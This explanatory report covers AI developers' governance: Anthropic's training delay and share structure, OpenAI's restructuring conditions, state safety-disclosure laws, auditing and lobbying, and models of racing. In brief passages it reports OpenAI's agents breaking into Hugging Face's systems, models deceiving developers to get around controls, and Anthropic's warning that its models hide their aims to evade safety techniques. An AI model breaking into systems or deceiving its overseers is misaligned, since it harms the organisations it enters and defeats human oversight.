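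Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued while Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, and that the company will extend the delay if its protections are still inadequate in January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make the next one more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research during those 14 days.

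*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic can sell some of the compute it does not use for training, which would initially offset part of the cost.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its protections are good enough and which research counts as safety work. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, so the announcement was less new than the headlines suggested. The post accepts that some delay probably took place, because a false statement in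 a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. It launched two upgraded models on 9 November, ten days before its stock market listing. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless. The delay did not obviously cost shareholders anything at first. Amodei described withholding Mythos as the greater sacrifice, because Anthropic already had a leading model that it could have sold.

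### Whether rivals copy caution

Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" in standards and make the risks worse. He believes a careful company can also start a "race to the top".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how hiring can spread safety practices between competing companies. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing it from a few candidates. Because skilled staff are scarce, a rival that copied the practice could gain more from better hiring than it lost in speed.

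There is some evidence that competition spreads safety commitments. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators. But they could also have been responding to governments or to their own worries about the technology. thezvi adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it helps with hiring.

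Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. If the leader slows down enough to lose its place, it has less influence over the others.

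## Who can overrule commercial interests inside a company

A leading AI developer that slows down loses sales and influence, so its managers have strong reasons to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body power over the company's board, hoping it would put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Its ability to do so depends on directors' legal duties, and even more on who can replace the directors.

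### What the law asks of directors

Directors of an ordinary company may spend money on safety if they expect the company to benefit eventually. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in a Delaware court that Meta's directors should also consider the harm the company does to the wider economy, because that harm hurts investors who own shares in many companies. A judge dismissed his suit in 2024.

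A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's business both have this form. In its registration statement, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also consider the people its conduct materially affects.

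The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest, so two boards can both comply with it and make opposite decisions. Suppose eight more weeks of tests would cost $2 billion in sales and lower the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. A board that thinks the accident would do $5 trillion of damage would value the tests at $5 billion and wait, while a board that expects $500 billion of damage would value them at $500 million and release the model.

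Under Delaware's statute, a court accepts such a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, so the people an accident would harm cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would cost $26 billion. Since the listing, $2 million of shares has been enough, which is about 22,500 shares at the 20 November price of $88.91. A charity worried about AI safety could therefore buy the right to sue, but it would still have to show that no sensible director would have agreed with the board, as would an investor who thought the company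 too cautious.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates voting power from financial ownership more thoroughly than most listed companies do. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's five classes of shares.

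| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Does it share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
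| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |

General matters include shareholders' proposals and the election of the remaining directors. The founders' 50.1% of the votes does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote on how to use that 50.1%, so any four of the seven can decide, and Dario Amodei cannot decide alone. If the founders cannot agree, these votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through personal shares, Financial Express reports, so all seven together could cast about 61%.

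Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees themselves. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue a purpose instead of making money for beneficiaries. At first the trustees elected one of five directors, and their share of the board grew over time to a majority.

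The expertise of Anthropic's trustees has shifted. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Anthropic has since announced Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke has experience making unpopular decisions, but he would need someone else to tell him whether a test result was alarming.

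Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, and so exempts it from some independence rules. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee. She can therefore help choose candidates for the board that supervises her, although the trust still elects the majority.

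### Who can change the trust

The trust's independence matters little if the people it supervises can abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published before the company's prospectus, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or end the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

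thezvi's reading of the October prospectus is that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would put the decision in the hands of insiders, who may care more about the company's purpose than a pension fund does. But they also own a great many shares, while the trustees own none.

Anthropic's trust will become stronger if the company's founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust would keep its majority of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. Shareholders would vote on only about a third of the board each year, which would slow down a takeover.

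### A dispute over a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would add $1 billion a month to its revenue. Its managers want to release it, but the trustees want three more months of tests, which would cost the company $3 billion in revenue.

The trustees might not hear about the release in time, because they have a right to advance notice only of certain important board decisions, and managers could release a model without a board vote. The trustees also cannot order a delay. They cannot dismiss the chief executive either, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. NDTV Profit found no such power in the 2026 prospectus.

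They can work through the directors. On a board of seven, the trust would elect four. If all four wanted the delay, they would win by 4 votes to 3, and they could replace a chief executive who refused. If one of them sided with the managers, the delay would fail by 4 votes to 3 until the trust replaced that director. A release takes a day, so customers could have the model before the new director had read the test results.

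If the trust won anyway, an investor who sued over the lost $3 billion would probably fail, because informed directors may lawfully choose to wait. The founders would be harder to deal with, because they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, or threaten to leave and take staff with them.

If the founders wanted a delay and investors objected, the investors could not outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. They could only complain or sell their shares. Anthropic's structure is therefore much better at protecting a delay the founders want than at forcing one on them.

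### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could directly dismiss the chief executive, a power Anthropic's trustees lack. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned as chief executive five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal put at risk. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

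The dispute over Altman's dismissal showed that a board can use its legal powers correctly and still lose if the staff and the main supplier of compute can leave together. It was not a simple contest between safety and profit, because the directors did not say that they had dismissed him over a safety decision.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel is right about the chief executive, because the trustees cannot dismiss him directly. But Hadfield is more convincing about what would happen if the trust's directors dismissed him, because the trust has no engineers or computers of its own.

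### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions before they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, which left the Foundation in charge of the business:

- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra protections or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it.
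- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, these conditions are stronger than Anthropic's arrangements. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh safety against profit, while OpenAI's are not. The committee can also stop a model without replacing any directors first. The attorneys general, unlike shareholders, have no stake in the company's profits.

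The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. If new investment has reduced its stake from 26% to 20%, it is worth $250 billion at the company's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. A delay that lowered the company's value by 10% would leave the Foundation with $25 billion less for its charitable work. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the conditions require only two who do not. Directors who serve on both boards might find it hard to reject at the Foundation a decision they had supported at the company.

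Lawsuits have been a weaker check than the attorneys general. Musk, an early donor, sued to stop OpenAI from changing its structure, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October. The attorneys general's conditions may come under pressure again, because OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure lowered the price investors would pay, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen the conditions.

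### Founder control at Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet have no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. Their founders hold most of the votes and can elect the whole board, so no one inside either company can overrule them.

Founder control, often defended as a protection against impatient shareholders, also defeated shareholders at Meta who wanted more caution. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting activists who raised the issue at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. With one vote per share, the activists might still have lost, but Zuckerberg would have had to persuade other investors to reject their proposals.

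| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta and Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects most directors | The trust | The Foundation | The founders |
| Do they gain if the company's value rises? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How they could stop a release | By replacing directors | Through the Foundation's safety committee | Through managers or the board |
| Who could weaken the arrangement | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agreed | The founders, by giving up their extra votes |

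### What a stock market listing changes

The audited accounts that come with a stock market listing help outsiders judge a developer's incentives. For example, Financial Express reports that Anthropic disclosed that its five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it has reason to worry about how each would react to a delayed model release. But financial auditors do not check whether a model had enough safety tests.

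Shareholders can also sue a listed company if it misleads them and the share price falls when the truth comes out. This encourages managers to be accurate rather than safe, since a company that honestly warned investors about a danger would have a good defence.

The share price also puts pressure on managers. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They closed the next day at $88.91, 20% below the previous day's opening price. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that these trades were between investors and did not change the amount Anthropic had raised. But the fall cost each founder about $5.4 billion on paper.

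The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would reduce each founder's personal share of that loss to about $1.1 billion. The pledge gives them less selfish reason to protect the share price, but a founder who wanted to fund good causes would still want the price to rise.

Employees may feel the change more. In 2025 Anthropic let longer-serving staff sell up to 20% of their shares back to the company, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee who reached both limits kept shares worth $8 million. If the share price has since risen tenfold, she has $80 million, and a 10% fall would cost her $8 million, as much as her whole remaining stake was worth in 2025. If employees can help to overrule the trust, a long and expensive delay would give them a financial reason to do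 so.

Wealth can also make staff more independent. In 2023, OpenAI's staff depended on their managers to arrange a sale of their shares. That dependence ends once employees are free to sell on the stock exchange. Someone who has already sold $20 million of shares can afford to resign over a safety decision, or to support a delay that lowers the price of their remaining shares.

### Whether any charter survives competition

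Some critics think that none of these arrangements matters much, because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Frontier models cost so much that developers need money from large investors and cloud companies. Those backers prefer the developer that seems likely to earn the most, so one that gives up profit for safety will lose its funding and fall behind. On this view, a company will follow its charter only until doing so becomes expensive. If the board tries to enforce the charter anyway, the staff and the compute can move to another company, as they nearly did in 2023.

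By this argument, a developer needs enough profit to keep its backers, which may be less than the most it could earn. If it could make a profit of 130 and its backers would stay for 100, it could spend 30 on caution. Close competition might reduce the possible profit to 105, leaving only 5 for caution. The critics are therefore most likely to be right when several developers have equally good models.

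Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", but the public still bought $81 billion of its shares. Some buyers may not have believed that the company would give up much, and thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety in the same document. The sale is therefore weak evidence that investors will tolerate large sacrifices.

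Founder control gives Anthropic some protection from shareholder pressure. Eleven days after the listing, the company announced that it had postponed training its next model, and shareholders had no vote. Anthropic also has time before it must ask investors for more money. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale, according to Zinner. That apparently includes about $12 billion from extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026).

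The founders could use the same votes and money to speed up a release. If four of them decided that a rival was about to pull ahead, investors who wanted more tests could not outvote them either, and only the trust's directors could stop the release.

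## Disclosure laws, audits and lobbying

When nobody inside a company will stop a risky release, outsiders can do so only if they know about the risk and have some legal power over the company. In the United States, the main disclosure rules for frontier developers come from similar laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's governor signed the first, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The European Union (EU) has its own rules in the AI Act.

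### What developers must disclose

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they look for and respond to catastrophic risks, as well as a summary of risk tests with each new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

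The EU's duties cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test them for severe risks and report serious incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
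| What the public sees | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and a redacted audit | A summary of the training data |
| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Technical documents and incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
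| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | A private auditor; attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

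California's SB 53 normally requires developers to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. New York defines incidents the same way.

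No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so these laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack only if it fitted the exception for deception. Even then, the report would have gone to a state office. Neither law requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model has entered, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

EU law has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident can exclude incidents that do no physical damage. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model as serious incidents.

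### What they may withhold

California and New York let developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Suppose a developer removes two pages on a failed test and says they contained trade secrets. A reader can't tell whether the pages described a valuable method or an embarrassing result. An official could find out by comparing the full and redacted versions, but neither law assigns anyone to do this routinely. The original New York bill would have let the attorney general see the full safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

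Officials also learn about models the public has never heard of, because every three months large developers must send them a summary of the risks from using models internally. California lets developers choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while New York requires the state's agreement. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

The public will get only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. With so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

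New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held company to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more. If OpenAI went public, it would have to tell New York less about its owners than it does now.

### Fines and enforcement

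Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $7.7 million an hour. The largest fine in any of the three state laws is therefore worth less than half an hour of its revenue:

$3 million ÷ $7.7 million an hour = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes

New York can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement, or $365,000 a year. The EU can fine developers much more, but its limit depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in 2025, so the EU could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026. If it earned $68 billion in a year, the next year's limit would be about $2 billion.

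A developer that expected a new model to earn $1 billion a month would make back a $3 million state fine in about two hours. The laws still have some value, because a lawsuit by an attorney general would also bring bad publicity and could force the developer to hand over documents.

Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. A company that promises 1,000 hours of tests breaks the law if it does only 900, but it could probably do 100 legally if it had promised only "appropriate" tests.

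It is too early to judge how strictly officials will enforce these rules. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by December 2026, California had not yet published its first yearly summary, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws may not survive. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these two could be prime targets (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

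### Protection for whistleblowers

California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Their employer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids it.

The danger must be specific, substantial and able to lead to a catastrophe, but it doesn't have to involve a broken law. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo had argued for this kind of protection in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, because California already protected people who report lawbreaking. A developer could follow every rule and still train a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous.

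If a company fires a safety researcher after she reports such a danger, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and tell the directors about the reports every quarter.

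Other employees have less protection. California's older law protects an engineer outside the safety team if she reports a crime or a broken rule, but SB 53's new protection for reporting dangers that break no law doesn't cover her. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to a journalist, and it can't make up for the share value and job offers that people may lose by speaking out.

Illinois has similar protections. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, though the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

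### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must know enough about the safety of frontier models. The auditor's report must explain each way the developer has failed to comply and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

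Law firms disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe it as a check on all the developer's duties under the law, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits it to the section on safety frameworks. If the narrower reading is right, the auditor won't have to check whether the developer reported incidents. Either way, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and a weak framework is easier to follow.

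The developer also hires the auditor, which can give the auditor a financial reason to write a soft report even if it owns no shares in the developer. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. If an honest, harsh report would lose it the client, writing one would cost it $15 million. If a soft report had a 10% chance of being exposed later, and exposure would cost the auditor $50 million, the expected cost of writing one would be $5 million. The auditor could therefore expect to be $10 million better off with the soft report.

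An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way around this problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the people who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists assigned some factories randomly chosen auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their work rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited polluted less.

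New York and Illinois could pay AI auditors in this way, since both states already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. But judging whether a model is safe is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a smaller step, a public register of AI auditors where people could also report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to spot an auditor with a bad record, but developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

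### The White House accord and the FTC

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to set up:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work
- An outside auditor or evaluator
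- An independent committee of the board that oversees the results

Only the outside auditor is separate from the company, and the company doesn't have to publish the auditor's findings. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop their models. Its text suggests that governments might later turn the four layers into law, but that still wouldn't limit the speed of development.

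The audits could still reduce risk if they led to better safety research. In Gan's main case, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they would speed up in response, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has more power to demand answers. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had been going on for weeks.

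The FTC can order companies to hand over internal documents, though an investigation doesn't mean that anyone has broken the law. It can also act against a company that deceives its customers, so a developer that advertised safety tests it had never done could face FTC action even in a state with no AI law. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally gets an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

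### What investors learn

Investors have stronger rights to information than the public does. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page prospectus to risks, by CBS News' count. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several warnings that would also interest a safety regulator. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The models also do some of the company's safety research, and a badly behaved model could undermine that work.

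The threat of shareholder lawsuits gives companies a strong financial reason to include such warnings. If the discovery of a hidden danger pushed Anthropic's shares from the $83 offer price to $73, the buyers of its 956 million new shares could claim up to $9.56 billion. That is more than 9,000 times California's largest fine for a single violation.

Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models could claim that money only if she had also bought shares. Otherwise she would have to sue over the harm itself, which a clear warning to investors would not repair.

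Chakravorti (2026) makes a related criticism in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. He argues that the prospectus treats harms to other people as risks to Anthropic. It mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and never mentions that workers may lose their skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti has a stake in this proposal because he runs a register of AI harms that he would use to check such a statement, but his distinction between risks to the company and harms to other people is sound.

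### Lobbying and election spending

Developers and their investors also try to influence the rules. According to the California State Assembly, the youth-led campaign group Encode Justice was among SB 53's sponsors, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

The bill became weaker before it passed. An analysis by the California Legislature lists several changes:

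- The largest fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.

The list doesn't show who asked for each change. The evidence of influence is clearer in New York. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), technology companies there pressed their views "aggressively" and led the governor to soften the RAISE Act.

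Some of the money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, the Wall Street Journal reported. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. These figures are early commitments, not either side's total spending on the 2026 elections.

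Large American companies are not the only ones to lobby. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, pushed for exemptions that would help open-source developers such as the French company Mistral.

### Whether warnings protect the leaders

Critics say leading developers warn about AI partly to win rules that would hold back cheaper rivals. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheap Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. John Thickstun of Cornell University, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks that when OpenAI calls its technology dangerous, it also implies that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status".

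The leading developers do have high prices to protect. At the prices Hindustan Times gives, sending a model a million tokens (pieces of text) and receiving a million back would cost $5.80 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and $30 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A rule that kept GLM-5.2 out of the American market would make it easier for Anthropic to charge about five times as much.

Rules can also favour large companies without banning anyone. An audit that cost $5 million a year would take 1% of a developer's revenue if it earned $500 million, but less than 0.01% if it earned $68 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies from most requirements.

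Restricting open-weight models could also make people less safe. Hugging Face's chief executive said that a model from Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, had been "a key part of our defense" when OpenAI's agents attacked.

But a developer could sincerely want regulation and still benefit from it. As the models of racing suggest, a company that felt trapped in a race would have good reason to ask for a rule that applied to every developer, even if it did not want to keep out smaller rivals.

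The details of what a company asks for can help outsiders tell the two motives apart.

| What to look at | If it wants protection from cheap rivals | If it wants relief from the race |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the strictest limits | Small and open-weight developers | The leading developers, including itself |
| Penalties | Low enough for a rich company to ignore | High enough to stop the leaders from cheating |
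| Private lobbying | It asks for exemptions for itself | It asks for the same rules as in public |
| After it loses the lead or regains it | Its position changes to suit it | It supports the same rule |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether developers lobby out of self-interest. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law, though the law's strictest duties apply to large developers like Anthropic. But the company already published much of what the law requires, so it had little to lose by supporting it. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials to weaken the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, which looks more like self-interest.

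Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, which is very critical of Anthropic, says that the White House took the company's warnings about Mythos seriously and blocked Fable, a version meant to be safer. If the warnings were only a sales tactic, they backfired.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's views on Chinese open-weight models are weak evidence of their motives. Some of these models are now close to the frontier, so a company that wanted to slow the race would need any limit to cover them, but so would a company that wanted to protect its prices. Support for a strict limit on its own largest training runs would be much better evidence that a developer wanted relief from the race.

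## Agreements among rivals to slow down

A developer that wants relief from competitive pressure could also try to agree with its rivals to slow down. Each company would need to believe that the others were complying, and competition law might forbid the agreement.

### What makes cooperation likely

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines when competing developers would cooperate on safety. Developers cooperate, in the paper's sense, when each takes proper precautions, even if they still compete for customers.

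Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful. Each gains 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gains 9 by arriving first and the other gains nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival will be careful.

- Expected gain from being careful: 10 × p
- Expected gain from being careless: 9 × p + 4 × (1 − p)

Being careful is the better choice only if p is above 80%. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, lists five factors that help. One is trust, which is p itself. The table shows the other four, with a change to the example that would lower the trust required from 80% to 50%.

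| Factor | Change in the example | Case from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: everyone gains more from safe development | Both careful: 13 each instead of 10 | Airlines do better business because governments watch over their safety |
| Low exposure: a careful company loses little if a rival cheats | Careful alone: 3 instead of 0 | Electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that kept using lead was no threat there |
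| Low advantage: a cheat gains little | Careless alone: 6 instead of 9 | A company that ignored the USB standard would make connectors that fit few devices |
| Shared downside: everyone suffers from carelessness | Both careless: 1 each instead of 4 | After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry paid for a private body to evaluate its plants |

Short leads make it hard for frontier developers to agree to slow down, because a developer that keeps the agreement could quickly lose its position to a rival that breaks it. But they share an interest in avoiding an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry.

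### When two companies would pause

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

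*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could strike at any time and end both companies' profits. The companies can race or advance only as fast as safety research does.

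In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far the leader has gone beyond the safe point. The outcome then depends on four quantities, shown here with invented values:

- α (alpha), how fast a company's profit grows when it develops at full speed: 15% a year
- β (beta), how fast its profit shrinks when its rival develops at full speed: 5% a year
- g, the speed of safety research as a share of full speed: one half
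- λ (lambda), the yearly rate at which disasters occur beyond the safe point

If both companies race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10% a year. If both pace themselves, profits grow half as fast, at 5%. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 points of growth, and is worth the danger to the companies if λ is below 5%. A company that slows to the safe pace while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α, or 7.5 points. These two cutoffs create three regions:

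- **λ below 5%:** The companies race, and no lasting agreement to pace themselves can hold.
- **λ between 5% and 7.5%:** Either outcome can last. If both race, neither gains by slowing down alone, and if both pace themselves, neither gains by speeding up.
- **λ above 7.5%:** Pacing can last but constant racing cannot, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

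An agreement matters most in the middle region. If λ were 6% and the companies discounted future profits by 12% a year, pacing would be worth about 14.3 years of current profit to each company, compared with 12.5 for racing. But a company that slowed down alone would just lose its lead.

Faster safety research makes agreement easier. If it advanced at 80% of full speed, the companies would give up less by staying safe, and the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 3%.

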